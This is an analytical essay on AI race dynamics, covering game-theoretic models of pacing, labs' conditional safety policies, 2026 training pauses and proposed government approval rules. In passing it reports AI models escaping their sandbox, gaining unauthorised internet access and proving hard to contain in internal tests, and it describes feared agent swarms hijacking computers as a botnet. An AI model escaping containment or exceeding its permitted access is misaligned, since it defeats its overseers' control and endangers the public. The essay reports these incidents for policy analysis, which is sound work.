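The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often call it, only if the risk of catastrophe is low. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and both sides get zero if nobody builds. If its rival has paused, a side gets zero by pausing too, or an average of (1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D* by building alone, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. It should pause if *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

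Above that threshold, the race is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it is not. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a side cannot lose if its rival has really stopped.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and do the same. If each is slow to detect that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse for a while, because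 each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, disaster becomes more likely the further that firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

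Racing firms advance faster than safety knowledge by 1 − *g*. If both race, the rival's progress cancels part of each firm's gain, so racing together adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of profits. A firm's own extra progress adds (1 − *g*)*α* by itself. These are the two cutoffs for *λ*, the disaster rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
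- Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that keeps racing.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is still an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and *λ* is 0.9. If its rival is committed to racing, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing too. The difference is less than 2%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing.

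Between the cutoffs, a government would mainly have to convince each firm that the other will slow down, since both would then have reason to comply. Below the lower cutoff, it would have to restrain both continually, because both would rather race. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, firms are more patient, or the danger is greater. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier still if firms also counted losses to society.

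Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can speed up internally for some time before it releases a model and its rival finds out. If that delay is six months and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Between the cutoffs, and provided that the danger stays limited however far ahead a firm gets, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators embedded in both companies could shorten the delay.

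The finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, which seems to contradict this, comes from a model in which teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. Those teams can use information about capabilities only to judge when a risk might be worth taking. Firms that compete for years, whose situation is closer to that of AI developers in 2026, can use the same information to check whether a rival is keeping its word.

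### What is another month worth?

None of these models estimates how much each motive contributes to speed, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, attempts to. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a constant share of its compute into capabilities research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. In the base case, there are three developers, each putting half its compute into capabilities research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes the duration and the probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either.

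A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them hope to gain. Keeping a powerful model in use creates danger that accumulates over time, and training a stronger one creates danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. A delay therefore gives developers more safety knowledge at each stage, but exposes them to the dangers of each stage for longer.

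Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", *V*, which is the reduction in risk from one more month of delay. He measures risk as cumulative hazard, which can be added up over time. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. A *V* of 1% means that a month's delay lowers *H* by 0.01. In the base case, *V* is high when developers go fast and falls as they slow down. They keep slowing until *V* no longer makes up for what they would lose by delaying another month. Gan calls that loss the hurdle, and it depends on who decides.

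If a common rule makes every developer wait a month, the shared hazard falls by *V*. Their payoffs arrive a month later, which reduces their value by the monthly discount rate *r*, and nobody's chance of winning changes. Developers gain from waiting as long as *V* is at least *r*. At an annual discount rate of 3%, *r* is 0.25% a month.

**Separate choices, with no prize for arriving first.** When only one of *N* developers waits, the shared hazard falls by only *V*/*N*. This also protects its rivals' stakes, but the developer counts only its own. It still loses *r*, so it waits only if *V* is at least *Nr*, which is 0.75% a month for three developers.

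In a race, developers compete for a commercial prize worth Π, on top of a stake *B* that every surviving developer keeps. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a year's head start gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. Three evenly matched developers each have a one-third chance of the prize, and one that waits a month lowers its chance by *κ* × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. The prize is worth three times *B*, so each developer expects 2*B* in total and loses 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of that total, by waiting a month.

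The general expression for that loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, here one half. Adding the cost of discounting, a racing developer waits only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

A racing developer thus refuses any delay that removes less than 8.3% of the hazard, while the same companies under a common rule would accept a delay that removed about 0.25%. The table shows the consequences, including those for a fourth case in which developers compete for the prize but each counts all the harm its own research could do to the others. The fourth case's length of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

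| Situation | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no prize for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize, but each developer counts all the harm from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

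In this model, three equally careful companies race because each wants the prize and ignores its rivals' losses. By Gan's reasoning, even the deal that Amodei thought he and Hassabis could reach on their own would have to be binding, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

The common rule in the table maximizes the companies' joint profits and gives no weight to the public's losses. Even so, it nearly halts capability research, and progress continues mainly because compute doubles every six months. A government is unlikely to impose a rule this strict. If a common rule may delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best one has developers spend 7.7% of their compute on capabilities, and the risk is 47%.

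### Does the prize or the neglect of others matter more?

How much the prize adds to the risk depends on whether it is removed first. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first start counting all the harm from their own research, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

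The two effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the harm it causes acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Gan's average over both orders is 65%.

The prize matters less if the race is less dangerous. When the risk at full speed is 25%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap if done before removing the neglect of others and 20% if done after, an average of 44%. The neglect of others then explains the larger part of the gap. A common rule still lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%.

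The results are sensitive to how much a head start is worth. If *κ* is half as large, racing developers devote only 8% of their compute to capabilities, and the risk falls to 49%. If it is twice as large, they devote all the compute not used for safety research to capabilities, and the risk rises to 81%. A government could therefore slow a race without regulating research, by making it less valuable to arrive first. Gan does not examine such measures, but a rule that made it easier for customers to switch to a later model might have this effect.

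### Restraint, safety spending and openness

If one of the three developers adopts the common-rule pace alone, the others reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. They slow down a little because they are now more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restraint achieves a similar share, with 30% of a common rule's gain when the developer cuts its research to 10% of its compute.

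When a developer restrains itself slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the stake that every survivor keeps, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. Gan's base case lies exactly on the boundary between these responses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm's commitment to caution slows its rivals, but this result may therefore depend on the size of the prize.

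Requiring more safety research only partly reduces the risk in a race, because each developer responds to the safer work by spending all its remaining compute on capabilities. If every developer has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk is about 4%.

Gan probably exaggerates this reaction, because the developers in his model place no value on the compute they use to serve customers and so lose nothing by moving all of it to research. A real company would lose the revenue from those customers. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since making speed safer also makes it more attractive.

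In Gan's model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, does not change the speed of the race, because each company still decides how much compute to use for capabilities and gains as much as before by arriving early. Making the same commitments compulsory would not change this. Audits could still reduce the risk by leading companies to do more or better safety work, but Gan does not model how well they would do that. Other economists have studied when disclosure and weak standards backfire.

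Complete openness would slow developers to the same pace as a common rule. If every company immediately published each discovery about capabilities, none could get ahead, so there would be no prize for being faster. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, so each company would weigh all of the added danger against the benefit of arriving sooner.

Gan lists several reasons why real open-source releases fall short of this. Companies publish late, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. His model covers only the danger of losing control of AI and leaves out attackers who might use published discoveries, so the result alone is a poor argument for releasing the most dangerous capabilities.

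### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan's finding that the prize is powerful depends on his assumption about how fast developers race. He assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capabilities and calculated that *V* is 8.3% at that speed. Discounting and the neglect of others account for only 0.75%, so he chose *κ* to make the prize supply the rest. If developers also hurry out of ambition, or because they have promised to buy huge amounts of compute, his estimate of the prize's effect includes those motives too. Assuming that they spend 25% or 75% of their compute on capabilities instead barely changes the prize's share of the gap, but this doesn't confirm the finding, because Gan fits *κ* again each time.

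Developers might also hurry because they think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting the future and ignoring harm to others are enough to push them past the assumed speed, even without a rival or a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%. A common rule would still somewhat slow a developer that agreed with those estimates, because even at a risk of 5%, the value of a month at racing speed is 0.31%, slightly more than the 0.25% that a common rule requires.

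For a careful developer, the model's most important assumption is that everyone cares only about their own stake. A developer that counted everyone's losses equally would ignore the commercial prize, because whatever it won, another company would lose. If it also thought its rivals were as safe as it was, its hurdle would fall to 0.25% a month even if it acted alone, the same as under a common rule.

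A careful developer, however, believes that its own victory would be safer. Let *d* be the extra probability of disaster after the takeoff if a rival wins instead. This belief can take the place of the prize in Gan's formula. With three level developers, a month's delay lowers the careful one's chance of winning by 1.67 points, and each lost point matters in proportion to *d*. The delay also removes *V*/3 from the shared hazard. Leaving discounting aside, the careful developer should wait if

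*V* > 0.05 × *d* / (1 − 2*d*/3).

The denominator compares the loss with how well the developer expects things to go on average. The hurdle is about 1.2% a month for a gap of 20 percentage points, 3.75% for 50 points, and 7.5% for 75 points, which is the same as the commercial prize contributes in Gan's race. To justify racing as hard as a company that only wants the prize, a careful developer would have to believe that a rival's victory was 75 points more likely to end in disaster than its own.

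That is an extreme belief, but the result depends on how dangerous the race is. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the value of a month at racing speed is only 1.7%. With *κ* unchanged and discounting included, a gap of about 20 points is then enough to justify racing. The careful developer's case for racing is therefore strongest when the race is fairly safe and the wrong winner would be very dangerous. This fits better with the fear of misuse by a hostile government than with the fear of losing control of AI, because speeding up makes an accident during the race more likely whoever is in front.

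When several developers each believe they are the safest, they all go faster than they would if they trusted one another. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) report in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that government subsidies meant to help safety-conscious developers win do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

As in the worked example, a common rule removes this motive, and audits that make rivals safer weaken it. If audits cut the gap from 20 points to 5, the careful developer's hurdle would fall from 1.2% to about 0.3% a month. The accord might therefore slow a company that hurries because it fears its rivals, but it would not slow one that hurries for the prize.

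## What happens when one careful developer slows down alone?

In Gan's model, when one of three developers slows down alone, it achieves only about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. Several frontier developers have taken a similar view in their safety policies, under which they will hold back more if their rivals do too. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work while their rivals remained free to continue.

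### Promises that depend on rivals

The oldest of these promises, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, was about assisting a safety-conscious rival project. In April 2025, OpenAI also addressed rivals that take less care. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the policy also requires safeguards during development. But when OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

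OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk while falling well below its original standard, because once a rival's unsafe model is on the market, a similar one from OpenAI may add little to the total danger. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*).

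Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations across the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent protections.

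In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made the exception central. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful of the others would determine how fast the field moved, and the paused company could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

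The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ widely for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not steal and misuse the model, that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

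Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It defines this as a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
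- **All its competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can.

Neither promise covers a race in which a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation in the usual argument for speed. With American developers only a few months apart, the first promise might lapse soon after it took effect. The second requires evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Because a pause in those cases is optional, rivals cannot count on it.

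Government oversight could trigger the second promise. If a law required every developer to make the same safety argument and an inspector confirmed that they had, Anthropic would have the evidence it now lacks. Its own policy would then require it to delay any highly capable model whose protections fell short of its rivals'.

### Asking to slow down together

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

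The signatories wanted governments to make sure that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People at competing companies could easily support this request because it did not delay their work. Their support still shows that people who run frontier research were also worried about the pace, and that they thought their companies could not solve the problem without a government.

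Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He now wanted to slow the improvement of capabilities for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that the danger was near. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

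His plan has three steps, each needing the agreement of more parties than the one before.

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

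Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A sincere promise to slow down if others do can therefore have no effect, because the companies may not be free to make the agreement it depends on.

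The companies' replies were friendly but committed them to little. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would "do the same". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the proposal. Hassabis did too, but said parts of the plan would need another look, though the direction was correct. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent evaluators but also wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", and said a handful of organizations should not control it. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering".

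Altman copied the promise that delays a company the least. Evaluators can do their work while the company continues at full speed. Agreeing with the direction of the second step did not require anyone to delay training a model.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work before Amodei's essay appeared. After an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running, the company announced on August 18 that it was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the decision, but the pause was narrower than that headline suggests. According to Axios, it was to last two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards for good results.

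The second pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that before work resumed, the company made changes so that frontier training runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

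If the first pause lasted as long as planned, OpenAI stopped at least part of its frontier training for about 25 of the 44 days between August 18 and October 1. That is a substantial interruption for a company that says it is in a close race, and no law required it. This is good evidence that restraint is possible despite competition.

The two pauses are weaker evidence that a developer will give up speed for safety in general. A company whose models keep getting out of their test environments has ordinary reasons to stop, including harm to its customers and reputation and the risk of legal claims. Both pauses also followed a specific failure that engineers could try to fix. Stopping for a danger that nobody had yet seen and that had no obvious repair would be harder, because the developer would have no clear point at which to start again.

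Anthropic, meanwhile, had a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, by mid-September, when Amodei was calling for a slower pace. White reports that the company decided not to submit it for testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic announced a delay in its own training two months after OpenAI had resumed.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It was due to start in November and will now start in January 2027 at the earliest. The delay is mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend).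 Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision.

News reports sometimes conflate this with two other restraints. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's description of both. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for models of that strength. It also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. Together, the three measures affect training, internal use and release.

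Pausing a release gives up revenue, but Anthropic can keep using the model for research. Limiting internal use slows that research. Delaying pretraining postpones the next model, although engineers can make up part of the lost time by preparing a better training run.

Reassigning staff may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay does. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company could extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

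This is the best example so far of a frontier developer slowing down without an accident forcing it to, but the company was under other pressures. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Because Anthropic recruits on its reputation for caution, ignoring this criticism could have made hiring harder.

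Better security also protects a lead. A thief who copied the weights of Anthropic's best model would gain in a day what took the company months to build, and might hand it to a careless rival. Spending six weeks to prevent that can make sense even for a developer that puts staying ahead above everything else. Time spent on alignment is a clearer sacrifice, although customers benefit from models that follow instructions reliably.

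Amodei still rejects a complete halt, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever ceased to believe that safe AI is possible, he adds, "we would stop". Unlike the promises in the company's policy, this one does not depend on what rivals do, but on the judgment of people whose company would largely lose its purpose if they lost that belief.

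### Does restraint spread, or does it hand over the lead?

Supporters of going first expect other companies to follow. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and Johnson sees the November delay as a nudge for other frontier companies to call for a larger halt. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it.

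These statements show that restraint has become respectable among the leading companies. They are much weaker evidence that one company's restraint caused another's. OpenAI paused in August and September because of its own incidents, the first of which came before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's example might have influenced Anthropic's delay, but Amodei gives other reasons for it. The clearest case of copying is still Altman's promise to admit evaluators.

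The main evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind. Hassabis had praised Amodei's plan in September, but on November 29 the Financial Times reported that the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with part of the recent gains in its Gemini models and their faster releases. The next day, another leading developer announced a small restraint on that same process. The change of leadership also matters because Amodei said in January that he was confident he and Hassabis could settle the pace between them, and an understanding between two executives may not hold when one of them changes jobs.

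In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that by racing to build superintelligence while promoting good practices, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this does more harm than good if the practices are still far from adequate. On this view, a six-week delay does little to offset years of encouraging rivals to race.

According to Gan's figures, a six-week delay lowers one company's chance of being first by roughly 2.3 percentage points in an evenly matched race among three companies. Under the condition in the earlier worked example, if rivals' systems are 20 points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the delay reduces total risk only when the six weeks of work cut the company's own risk by more than about 1.5 points. If the gap is 5 points, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough. A careful developer can therefore justify a short delay even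 if no rival follows, provided it uses the time for useful safety work.

The events of 2026 fit that modest estimate. OpenAI is still Anthropic's main competitor in December, so its pauses did not visibly lower its rank. But a company's rank is a poor measure of its lead, and outsiders cannot see how advanced each company's unreleased models are. They also cannot know what Google or Anthropic would have done in September if OpenAI had kept training. A rival that releases a model during a pause might have released it anyway, and one that waits might not have a model ready.

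A few weeks is also too short to test the fear behind the conditional promises, that a careless rival will overtake a developer that stops for as long as safety requires. Anthropic's decision in January may be more informative. If the company is dissatisfied with its progress and extends the delay while Google's releases keep speeding up, it will give up more of its lead with no assurance that anyone else will wait.

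## How does a requirement for government approval change the calculation?

A careful developer that delays a release gives its rivals time to win its customers. If releases needed government approval, those rivals would have to get it too, so the careful developer might lose much less by waiting. How much less depends on what developers need permission to do, which of them need it, how the government decides and how long it takes. In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of new models and used export controls to force two of the most capable ones off the market for 18 days. A Senate bill that would have made review compulsory failed in September.

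### A delay or a test?

For illustration, suppose two developers finish training similar models on the same day. The careful one then spends 40 days on safety work, and the careless one spends 10. Without any review, each releases its model as soon as that work is done, so the careless developer gets a 30-day head start with customers.

If a government adds a fixed 60-day review that every model passes, the release dates become day 70 and day 100. The public has more time to prepare, but the careless developer is still 30 days ahead.

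If approval requires a test that careless work fails, a careful developer can win approval first even if it submits its model later. Suppose the test takes 20 days. The careless developer submits its model on day 10, fails on day 30, spends 30 days on repairs and passes a second test on day 80. The careful developer submits on day 40 and passes on day 60.

| Rule | Careful developer releases | Careless developer releases | Who is ahead |
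|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 40 | Day 10 | Careless, by 30 days |
| Fixed 60-day review | Day 100 | Day 70 | Careless, by 30 days |
| 20-day test, careless developer fails once | Day 60 | Day 80 | Careful, by 20 days |
| 20-day test, both pass first time | Day 60 | Day 30 | Careless, by 30 days |
| 20-day test, careless developer exempt | Day 60 | Day 10 | Careless, by 50 days |

A standard can reward care, which a delay alone does not do. A careless developer that expected to fail the test would do better to spend 40 days on safety work from the start and release on day 60. The test would then make it behave like the careful developer, though no rule required it to slow down.

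This works only if the test catches careless work reliably. Let *p* be the probability that the careless developer fails its first test. Failure costs it 50 days (30 for repairs and 20 for the second test), so its average release date is day 30 + 50*p*. Doing the safety work first is faster, on average, only if *p* is above 60%. For a test that lasts *T* days, the condition is

*p* > 30 / (30 + *T*).

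A 5-day test has to catch careless work about 86% of the time, but a 60-day test only has to catch it a third of the time, because a developer that fails must repeat the long test. A test's length can therefore make up for its unreliability, but a longer test delays every developer.

A fixed review also looks better if developers can do safety work while it runs. If both developers submit their models on the day training ends, both can release on day 60, and the careful developer's 40 days of safety work don't delay its release. But it still gains no advantage over the other developer, and the reviewers have to examine a model whose safeguards are unfinished.

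### The race can move inside

The example is about who reaches customers first. But a careful developer worries more that a careless rival will build very powerful AI first, and a model can help its developer build such AI without ever being released. If a law restricts only releases, a company can keep using a model for AI research while it waits for approval, or even after the model has been denied approval.

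Suppose each developer in the example lets its researchers use the new model after its first round of safety work, and the model doubles the pace of research. The careless developer starts on day 10 and the careful one on day 40. On day 60, the careful developer releases first. By then the careless one has done research that would have taken 110 days at the old pace, and the careful one has done 80 days' worth. Failing the test costs the careless developer revenue, but it keeps its 30-day lead in research. Its research may even speed up, since in the meantime it can use the computing capacity that would have served customers.

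This gap matters more as unreleased models get stronger. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company would not need release approval for a model it kept internal, so the rule would miss the models that worry these employees most.

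Money limits how long a company can race this way, since customers pay only for models they can use. But a company with more than $100 billion in cash, as Anthropic had when it filed to go public, could keep its best model internal for many months while selling older ones.

A law could instead require approval before a developer uses a new model internally, or before it trains one. Companies have begun to set up such checks voluntarily. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and Anthropic restricted its employees' use of a frontier model in November. To enforce such checks, a government would first have to know that the model existed, and people outside the company may not know until it is announced. The government would need inspectors or compulsory reports, and perhaps a direct limit on using models to build their successors.

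Most of the 2026 proposals begin to apply when a model is released. One possible exception is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose stated purpose is federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. Anthropic's June proposal (2026) is ambiguous about whether the government could restrict a model before release. It would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, which would also cover any internal models that were substantially riskier than the public ones. Outside evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models. A government agency could act if models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Because the document elsewhere uses "deploy" for internal use too, an agency might argue that it could restrict a model used only inside the company.

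### Who needs approval, and who decides?

A badly designed rule can make things worse, as the last row of the table shows. If the rule exempts the careless developer, the careful one has to add the test to the time it already spends on safety, and it falls 50 days behind instead of 30.

Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but they would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that training such models may become cheaper and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

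Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, used a capability threshold in a July bill. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). That definition would cover the small company's model. But a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until somebody has measured what the model can do.

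Someone also has to decide which models pass. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposal, Amodei wrote that governments should be able to block or reverse a release, but only because of the four risks that the tests cover, and with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A government agency or government-authorized private evaluators could do the testing.

The detailed proposal offers several ways to limit officials' discretion. Before acting, an agency would have to show that the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations; that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access; or that an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own opinion of how dangerous a model was would not be enough. It might also have to ask a court to impose the penalty, and it would have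 to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

These limits make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but they also make the agency depend on the evaluators. If a careless developer can choose a lenient evaluator, it lowers *p*, its chance of failing, and so gains less from being careful. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

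Anthropic's version is also weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. It sets no waiting period, and it does not list getting permission before each release among a developer's duties. An agency that found a violation could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. A careless developer might therefore still release on day 10 and face the penalties later. The threat of penalties would deter a company that expected to sell many more models, but it would be less effective against one that thought its current model would decide the race.

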